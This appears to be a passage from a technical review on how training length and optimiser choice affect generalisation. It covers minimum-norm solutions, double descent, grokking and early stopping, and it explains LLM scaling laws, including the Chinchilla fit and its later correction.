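All four models have a tolerance of zero, but their estimation errors range from 0 to 20. Gradient descent from zero returns the second model. Each step is a multiple of the training input (2, 1), so the only exact fit it can reach is where the line through zero in that direction crosses the line of exact fits. Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for linear models in general. SGD from zero can only reach linear combinations of the training inputs, and if it fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, called the minimum-norm solution.

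This preference can make a very large model more accurate than a medium-sized one. Suppose a linear model has d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the outputs contain noise of variance σ². On average, fitting the noise in n examples adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the population risk when d is below n − 1. For the minimum-norm solution with d above n + 1, it adds σ²n/(d − n − 1). With 50 examples and σ² = 1, this gives:

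| Number of features d | 5 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 550 | 5,050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk from noise | 0.11 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The harm is greatest near d = 50, where the model can only just fit the data. With many more features, the fitted noise spreads over so many small parameters that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs, and the error falls again. Researchers call this second fall double descent. It contradicts the classical expectation that estimation error rises with the size of the family.

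However, the minimum-norm solution also shrinks the signal. In this problem, it recovers on average n/d of each true coefficient, or 1% when d = 5,050. Overfitting is therefore harmless only when a few strong features contain the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise.

Lavie and colleagues demonstrate this with Legendre polynomials, scaled so that low-degree polynomials need smaller parameters than high-degree ones. Gradient descent then fits as much as it can with the low degrees and uses the high degrees mainly to fit the leftover noise. On average across three target functions, models with fewer polynomials than training examples did well only when the number of polynomials was tuned carefully. With more polynomials than examples, any sufficiently large number worked, although the scaling now affected the error.

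A small norm is still not a reliable sign of a good model. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, preprocessing handwritten digits differently reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390.

### What happens after the fit

For classifiers trained with the logistic loss, an exact minimiser may not exist. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is positive if the classifier is right and larger if it is more confident. Once a linear classifier is right on every training example, doubling its parameters doubles every z and lowers the loss, so the training loss can approach zero but never reach it.

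Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this case, the length of the parameter vector grows like log t after t steps of gradient descent. Its direction approaches that of the classifier with the widest margin, the one that an SVM would choose. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the difference in direction falls only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss becomes about a thousand times smaller, while the difference in direction only halves. The boundary between the classes can therefore still be moving when the training loss is very small.

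They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for thousands of epochs. During the long final phase of training, its error on validation images fell from about 12% to about 9%, while its validation loss roughly doubled. The loss rose because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes, and the logistic loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best time to stop training therefore depends on whether the developer wants few errors or reliable probabilities.

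Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of the result to a class of non-linear networks. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin keeps growing. The final direction of the weights meets the first-order conditions for the widest margin, but it may not give the widest margin.

Test error can also rise during training and then fall again. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image networks for up to thousands of epochs on data with some random labels. The test error of medium-sized networks fell and then rose, as the classical theory predicts. In large networks it fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent.

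The least-squares formula of Ali and colleagues can produce the same curve. In an invented example, one group of directions is learned quickly (s = 1), with a total signal of 1 and total noise of 0.5. Another group is learned a thousand times more slowly, with a signal of 1 and noise of 0.1.

| Training time t | Excess risk, fast group | Excess risk, slow group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
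| 1 | 0.335 | 0.998 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.980 | 1.480 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.820 | 1.320 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

Between t = 1 and t = 10, the model fits noise in the fast group and has learned almost nothing in the slow group. A developer who stopped at the first rise in validation loss would end with more than twice the excess risk they would get by finishing training.

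Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute epoch-wise double descent to this kind of overlap between parts of a model that learn at different speeds. They remove the double descent by giving different layers different step sizes. In the example, suitable step sizes would let both groups reach their best points at the same time, when the total excess risk would be about 0.42. Stopping then would give a lower risk than either the first minimum or finished training.

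The longest delays occur in grokking, where a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic on remainders. For division modulo 97, a network trained on half of the table fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get nearly all the other entries right. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, was among the most effective of the changes they tried to help the network generalise.

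*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined the parameters of a similar network during training. The part that performs the arithmetic in a general way formed gradually before test accuracy jumped, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The optimisation was far from finished when training accuracy reached 100%, because the penalty on the parameters could still fall a long way. A developer could not have judged the tolerance correctly from training accuracy alone.

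Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors can halt learning when a network trained without it becomes extremely confident. When they changed the calculation to avoid these errors, the networks grokked. All these tasks are small and follow an exact rule, so they show that a long plateau can end but not that it usually does.

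### Where early stopping still wins

Noisy labels remain the clearest case for stopping early. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) studies inputs that form clusters, with most labels in each cluster correct. Gradient descent first fits the label that dominates each cluster. To fit the wrong labels as well, it has to move the parameters much further from their starting values, so stopping in time avoids most of the damage.

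Early stopping can also help on ordinary data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with true labels and no explicit regularisation, its test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and ended at 59.8%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.6% and ended at 67.2%. They picked these peaks using the test set, which somewhat overstates the benefit a developer could expect. On CIFAR10 they found no benefit from early stopping. Training on randomly altered copies of the images raised the final ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 73.0%, a much larger gain than stopping the unregularised run at its peak.

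The strongest theoretical case for early stopping comes from logistic regression, the same setting in which the margin keeps growing. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the labels follow a logistic model, so even the best predictor is sometimes wrong, but that there are enough features to fit every training label. With a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic risk of gradient descent goes to zero as the sample grows, whereas if training continues indefinitely, the risk goes to infinity.

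For example, suppose the correct label for an input is "yes" with probability 0.8. The best log-odds for "yes" are log 4, or about 1.4, which gives an average loss of 0.50. If training raises the log-odds to 14, the loss is almost zero in the 80% of cases where the answer is "yes" and about 14 in the others, an average of 2.8. Further training raises the average loss without limit.

The parameters can grow without limit without changing which label the classifier picks, but fitting every label can still make the classifier less accurate. Wu and colleagues show that, for some problems of this kind, early-stopped gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows polynomially with the desired accuracy, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. The widest margin therefore does not prevent this loss of accuracy when the labels are inherently noisy. But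 their stopping time depends on the true parameters, so in practice a developer would have to choose it using validation data.

### Measuring the algorithm instead of the family

The exact minimiser is often not unique and sometimes does not exist, so several researchers analyse the behaviour of the training algorithm instead. One approach uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the returned model depends on any single training example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any input by at most ε. The average gap between the population and empirical risk of the returned model is then at most ε, however large the model family is.

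Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, use this to bound the excess risk over the best model in the family after T steps:

$$\text{average excess risk} \;\le\; \text{stability}(T) + \text{average tolerance}(T)$$

For smooth convex losses, the worst-case sum of an algorithm's optimisation error and its stability bound is provably at least a constant divided by √n at every step, where n is the number of training examples, so an algorithm that converges quickly cannot also be very stable.

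Gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated version, which uses momentum to converge faster, show the trade-off. Leaving out constants, the bounds for gradient descent are T/n for stability and 1/T for the tolerance. Those for the accelerated method are T²/n and 1/T², where the stability bound has a proof only for quadratic losses. With 10,000 examples, the sums are:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Accelerated method |
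|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 1 + 0.0001 = 1.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101 | above 1 |

Both methods have the same best bound of 0.02, but the accelerated method reaches it in a tenth of the steps and has to stop sooner. The rule has the same form as the classical one, with stability replacing the bound on the whole family. In a simulated logistic regression, Chen and colleagues found that their stability bounds reflected the real gap between training and test loss better than simple uniform bounds.

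The rule does not easily apply to networks that fit every label. If someone changes the label of one training image from "cat" to "dog", a network that fits all its labels changes its answer for that image. Its error against the original label goes from 0 to 1, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones. Weaker definitions of stability take the data into account, but researchers have found them difficult to use.

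Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, replace the bound with a measurement. They train the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on a fixed training set that it sees repeatedly and once on fresh examples throughout. The test error of the first network is then an exact sum:

$$\text{test error} = \text{test error with fresh data} + \text{extra error from reusing data}$$

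To obtain enough fresh data, they used a generative model to make about six million images resembling CIFAR10 and labelled them with a strong classifier. One network trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, and the other on five million images for one epoch. Their test errors stayed close until the first network had almost fitted its training set. The same pattern appeared across a range of network designs and training settings.

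For most of such a run, then, test error depends mainly on how fast the network learns from fresh data, and reusing data adds little error. The fresh-data term combines approximation error with the error from unfinished optimisation. The reuse term plays the role of estimation error, but it is defined for a particular algorithm at a particular step, so it does not require an exact minimiser. It also indicates when further training on the same data is likely to stop helping, but a developer with a single dataset cannot measure it directly, because that takes many times more data. For language models that repeat their training text, its size has to be estimated from separate experiments.

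Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, adapt the split to models that train in two stages. An encoder first learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers. A simple linear classifier, the probe, then learns from labelled examples of these lists. They divide the error into four parts:

- the limits of the architecture
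- information that the encoder's training leaves in a form the probe cannot use
- the finite data for the probe
- the finite data for the encoder

Across 169 vision models, the first part was negligible and the fourth was small. In the best recent models, the third was the largest. The split helped to predict which model suits which amount of labelled data. With all the labels, one encoder with more usable information reached 76% accuracy, compared with 74% for a rival. With only three labelled images per class, it reached 37%, compared with the rival's 63%. No part isolates unfinished optimisation, so a developer cannot use this split to decide when to stop training. The sizes of the parts also depend on the order in which the analysis introduces the limitations.

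### What theorists can prove now

Some recent proofs limit the size of the weights so that the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Jiao and colleagues' bound on the statistical error grows with a product of weight norms and the square root of the depth, but not with the width. They illustrate this with networks that solve a differential equation. Increasing the width from 16 to 512 multiplied the number of parameters by 785.5 and the weight norm by only 3.83, while the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%.

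The bound requires a limit on the norms, fixed in advance for the whole family. Nagarajan and Kolter found that weight norms in unrestricted networks grew with the size of the dataset, so training does not automatically keep them below such a limit. These proofs also assume that training finds an exact empirical minimiser.

Complete guarantees, which cover approximation, statistical and optimisation error together, exist for more restricted cases. The main regression result in the review concerns a parallel network, a weighted sum of many small networks with the same layout and separate parameters. Training uses projected gradient descent. After each step, the algorithm moves the parameters to the nearest permitted point if they have left a fixed region. The theorem has these conditions:

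- The inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, and the outputs rarely take extreme values. The true function has smoothness β, where a larger β means a smoother function.
- Each small network has a prescribed width and a depth proportional to log n, and its output has a fixed range.
- The parameters inside the small networks start at random values, and together they may move at most a distance of 1. The weights of the sum start at zero, and their absolute values have a limited total.
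- The number m of small networks grows faster than $n^{c(\log n+1)}$ for a certain constant c.
- Training takes m²n² steps of size 1/(m²n²). The algorithm returns the model with the lowest empirical risk along the way, with its outputs cut off at a fixed limit.

Under these conditions, the average excess risk is at most a constant times $(\log n)^5\,n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The proof relies on having so many randomly initialised small networks that some are almost certain to start close to the ones needed for a good approximation. Training then mainly has to find their weights in the sum, which is a convex problem if the small networks stay fixed. The limit on their movement keeps them nearly fixed.

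This argument also avoids the problem of non-unique minimisers, because it compares the trained network with an explicitly constructed network that approximates the true function well, rather than with $f_n$.

The guarantee is far from practical training. If β = 1 and there are two inputs, halving the main factor in the bound takes 16 times as much data. With ten inputs, it takes 4,096 times as much. For 1,000 examples, if c were 1, m would have to exceed a threshold above 10²³, and training would take more than 10⁵³ steps. The theorem also doesn't use the classical stopping rule. Training continues until the optimisation term is about 1/n, far below the other errors, because the theorem ignores the amount of computation required.

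According to Jiao and colleagues, a related result needs no projection and gets close to the best possible rate, but it requires full-batch gradient descent on another kind of parallel network. Complete guarantees for SGD exist in some specific regression models. Jiao and colleagues' regression proof does not cover ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way. For adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps using past gradients, they describe what an analysis would still have to establish.

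### Optimisers that reach different solutions

When the objective has a single minimum, it makes sense to compare algorithms by speed, because they all reach the same solution. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have carried this approach over from convex problems to neural networks. There it is incomplete, because the optimiser also affects which solution training finds and can restrict which functions a network learns in practice. They propose that researchers study these effects and design optimisers to produce solutions with desired properties, rather than judging optimisers by speed alone.

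The example with one training point shows the effect even for a linear model. Three optimisers start with a = b = 0 and take very small steps. Gradient descent moves in proportion to the gradient. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount. Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the largest gradient. The last column gives the population risk if the true rule is y = 2x₂, which also fits the training point.

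| Optimiser | a | b | Empirical risk | Population risk if y = x₁ | Population risk if y = 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Sign descent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Coordinate descent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Coordinate descent tends to find solutions with few non-zero parameters, which makes it the best of the three under the first rule and the worst under the second. The training point is not enough to determine which kind of solution is right, so a developer needs validation data or knowledge of the problem to choose. The classical split would count these differences as estimation error, although they come entirely from the optimiser.

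In this linear example, a second training point that is not a multiple of the first would leave only one exact solution, and all three optimisers would reach it if they converged. Pascanu and colleagues' claim extends beyond this case, because a non-convex network can have several separate minima even with unlimited data. Models that reach the same loss by different routes may then differ in ways the loss does not measure, including how safely they behave.

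## How do developers of large language models decide how long to train?

Developers of large language models usually choose the length of a training run before it starts. They estimate which combination of model size and amount of training text gives the lowest loss for their computing budget. Many then train a smaller model for much longer than that estimate suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

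During pretraining, a language model usually sees each piece of text about once, and its loss keeps falling slowly as new text arrives. Developers therefore cannot wait until the model fits its training data, as researchers did in many of the image experiments. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) argues that "converged" performance is probably a misnomer for large models of this kind, because if a model with 15 million parameters needs at least 500 billion tokens to converge, one with 1.3 billion would need trillions.

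### Stopping 10% above the converged loss

Developers rely instead on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many smaller training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When new text was plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps roughly followed

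$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where $N_c$ and $S_c$ are fitted constants. The model-size term is the loss that the model would approach if training never ended, and the step term is the extra loss from stopping after S steps.

With a fixed computing budget, a model with 1% more parameters can train for about 1% fewer steps. This lowers the model-size term of the loss by 0.077% and raises the step term by 0.76%. At the best split the two effects cancel, so the step term is 0.077/0.76 of the model-size term, or about a tenth. Training should therefore stop when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. Kaplan and colleagues compare this with training to within 2% of convergence. Stopping at 10% takes 2.7 times as many parameters to reach the same loss, but only about an eighth of the steps and 35% of the computation.

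This reasoning resembles Bottou and Bousquet's, but Kaplan and colleagues let the model grow, so with a fixed compute budget they trade the optimisation error from stopping training early against approximation error rather than estimation error.

Their fits also predicted that, as the budget C grows, the best number of parameters grows like $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of tokens like $C^{0.27}$. With a budget ten times as large, a developer should therefore use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

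### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, agreed that large models should stop before reaching their lowest possible loss, but concluded that they should train on far more text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation in three ways:

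- They recorded the loss throughout many runs and found which model had the lowest loss at each amount of computation. The best number of parameters grew like $C^{0.50}$ and the best number of tokens like $C^{0.50}$.
- They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs. The exponents were 0.46 and 0.54.

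All three methods suggest that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should roughly triple. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of Gopher, which was four times as large. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison included only two runs at that scale, but a smaller test had the same result. With $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the optimal size according to Kaplan's law.

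Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from those of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, which made shorter training look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also very small, and the best allocation of compute appears to change slightly with scale. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

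Later researchers found another cause in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Embeddings make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so counting them changes the slope of the fitted law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites one such study, in which including embeddings raised the fitted model-size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

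### How the risk split became a formula

The formula in the third method comes from the same split of the risk as Bottou and Bousquet's analysis. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a single pass over the data never produces the exact empirical minimiser. They therefore leave it out of the sum. In the notation used so far, with $\tilde f_n$ as the model that training returns and $f^*_F$ as the best model of its size, this gives

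$$R(\tilde f_n) = R(f^*) + \big[R(f^*_F) - R(f^*)\big] + \big[R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*_F)\big]$$

The last bracket is the sum of the estimation error and the optimisation error. The risk of the exact minimiser cancels when we add them, so it doesn't matter that a neural network may have many exact minimisers. However, a developer can no longer tell, without further experiments, how much of the remaining loss comes from too little text and how much from poor optimisation.

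Hoffmann and colleagues then give each part a simple form:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. The model-size term $A/N^\alpha$ is the approximation error, and the data term $B/D^\beta$ combines the estimation and optimisation errors.

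Theory motivates the three terms but does not fix their values. For two-layer networks, Hoffmann and colleagues expect the approximation error to shrink like $1/N^{1/2}$. They also cite a result that stochastic gradient methods cannot in general converge faster than $1/D^{1/2}$. They fitted lower exponents, α = 0.34 for $N$ and β = 0.28 for $D$.

They assume that the data term does not depend on model size, because known convergence rates for stochastic gradient methods do not. In Bottou and Bousquet's bound, however, the statistical term grows with the number of parameters.

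The assumption that training makes a single pass through the data is only approximately true, even for Chinchilla. Its training run covered the main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Runs that repeat most of their text need a different formula.

### Balancing model size against data

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to compute the gradient. If the budget is C, the number of tokens is therefore D = C/(6N), and the part of the loss that a developer can reduce is

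$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^\beta$$

At the best model size, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

$$-\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}} + \beta B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^\beta N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives the balance condition:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}$$

If the developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens to stay within the budget, the larger size lowers the loss by 1% of the left side, and the reduction in text raises it by 1% of the right side. If the right side is larger, a smaller model trained on more text would do better. When α and β are similar, the two terms themselves should be about the same size, much as Bottou and Bousquet recommended for their two errors.

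The table applies the condition to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses the original fit and a later fit by the research institute Epoch AI, in which E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

| Fit | Model-size term | Data term | α × model-size term | β × data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Original, as printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
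| Original, before rounding | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

Chinchilla was almost perfectly balanced according to the refit, but according to the original fit its data term was still too large, and Hoffmann and colleagues should have trained a smaller model on more text. Their third method did recommend about 40 billion parameters for this budget. They put the best size between 40 and 70 billion and chose 70 billion for reasons of data and computational efficiency.

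The balance between model size and data does not have to be exact. On the refitted formula, halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would raise the predicted loss by only about 0.005, and doing the reverse would raise it by about 0.004.

### A fit that stopped too early

The original fit was wrong because the program that computed it stopped before finding the best values. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI report discovering this when they tried to reproduce the third method. They recovered the model size, computation and loss of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of them, leaving out five outliers.

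One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the program had stopped too soon because it minimised the formula's average error over all the runs instead of the sum. Averaging over hundreds of runs made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold too early.

The unfinished fit implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula still less accurate, increasing the data term by about 13% for a run with 100 billion tokens.

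The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of their runs. Each refit stopped near its starting point, so the answers were nearly the same. They reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about 50 times as wide.

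Bottou and Bousquet's rule would have prevented the mistake, because it requires optimisation to continue until its error is no larger than the statistical error. The exponent was 0.454 in the unfinished fit and 0.513 in the refit, a difference of more than three times the refitted value's standard error of about 0.018.

Exact optimisation would also have taken very little computing time, because this was a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense. Each data point required a whole training run, so data were scarce and expensive, but fitting five numbers to a few hundred points is so quick that Besiroglu and colleagues did it 4,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Stopping early therefore made sense when training the language models, but not when fitting the formula to their losses.

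The faulty formula did not affect Chinchilla, but Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that relied on it, including some of Epoch AI's own. One of these studies calculated how much longer developers should train when they also have to pay to run the model.

For budgets of $10^{26}$ operations or more, over 150 times Chinchilla's, the corrected fit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The best ratio may also depend on data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

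Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether errors in the parameter counts could have distorted the result. The model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues reported differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same designs. Repeating the fit with three versions of the counts made no meaningful difference, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying all the model sizes by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, which resembles the disagreement over embeddings, made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. Their check supports the figure of 20 for the original experiments, but because it involved no new training runs, it does not show that the figure holds for newer designs or other kinds of text.

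### Why developers fix the length in advance

Stopping when the validation loss levels off works badly for large language models because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps reduce the loss quickly at first, but they also make the parameters jump around the low point instead of settling into it. Developers therefore reduce the learning rate during training, and much of the final improvement in loss comes as the steps become small.

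A common learning-rate schedule is the cosine schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate follows a cosine curve from its peak down to, for example, a tenth of the peak. The curve depends on the length of the run, so the developer has to know in advance when the run will end.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance dropped clearly when the learning-rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. The cosine formula shows why small overshoots matter little. The table gives the learning rate at the end of the run for each schedule they tried, ignoring the warm-up.

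| Schedule length ÷ run length | Final learning rate, % of peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 5 | 91 |

If a developer plans a run of 2 trillion tokens but stops it at 1 trillion, whether to save money or for safety reasons, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak. The model will have a higher loss than one whose run was planned for 1 trillion tokens from the start. Results from the middle of long runs therefore make short training look worse than it is.

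Comparing optimisers before the end of a run can be misleading. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' comparisons, AdamW, a variant of Adam with a modified form of weight decay, overtook Adam only after about 80% of the schedule, so a developer who stopped halfway would have chosen the worse optimiser.

Another schedule, warmup-stable-decay, makes it easier to postpone the decision. The learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a final phase. Since the constant phase does not depend on the total length, a developer can extend it and begin the decay later. The decay still takes a substantial part of the run. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 60 million parameters, trained on 192 billion tokens, had the lowest pretraining loss when the decay took up the last 20% of training.

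### Training far beyond the compute-optimal point

Chinchilla's ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training computation, but developers also pay to run the finished model. Each token a model processes or generates takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this reason for choosing a model below the compute-optimal size.

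Developers now train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below come from Watts and colleagues, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), and *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Llama is a family of models from Meta, and OLMo is a family of open research models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
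|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 260 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | about 3,000 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | about 4,000 |

High ratios of training tokens to parameters are much harder to reach with large models. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters would need 760 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as Llama 3 8B was trained on.

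Epoch AI's formula can be used to estimate roughly when the extra training is worthwhile. It predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reaching the same predicted loss would take the least compute with about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.64 trillion | 15 trillion |
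| Operations for training | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | $7.2\times10^{23}$ |
| Operations per token in use | $6.7\times10^{10}$ | $1.6\times10^{10}$ |

The smaller model takes 5.5 times as much computation to train as the larger one, but about a quarter as much to use. It uses less computation in total once users have processed about 11 trillion tokens with it. A developer should train the smaller model for longer if they expect heavy use, but not if they need the model for a single experiment.

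This calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the runs it was fitted to, none of which used more than about 500 billion tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the loss late in training tended to be higher than formulas fitted to earlier training predicted. They attribute this partly to repetitive training text, since a document that resembles many others teaches the model little. The smaller model may therefore need even more training than calculated, which would move the break-even point further away.

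In experiments with language models, long training still lowered the loss. The experiments measured how fast the loss falls as the computing budget grows and the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. Up to about 50 tokens per parameter, the loss fell more slowly at higher ratios. Between 50 and 1,700, the rate stayed roughly constant, and each doubling of computation reduced the loss by about 3.5%.

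### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Developers fine-tune almost all language models before people use them, and a lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. For each version, they chose the fine-tuning learning rate that worked best on the instruction task.

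Before fine-tuning, the models improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It did only about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

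The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse at about 2,500. The result therefore does not show whether larger models would avoid the effect at equally high ratios.

Another weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison is that all the versions came from a single run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

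More pretraining improves a model but also makes it more fragile, so fine-tuning damages it more. At first the improvement is larger than the extra damage. If the damage later grows faster than the model improves, more pretraining produces a worse final model. Smaller changes during fine-tuning delay this point, but they can also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

A simple approximation describes the fragility. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so moving the parameters by a distance r raises the pretraining loss by about

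$$\tfrac12\,\kappa\,r^2$$

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. If fine-tuning moves two models equally far, the one with ten times the curvature loses ten times as much of what it learned in pretraining.

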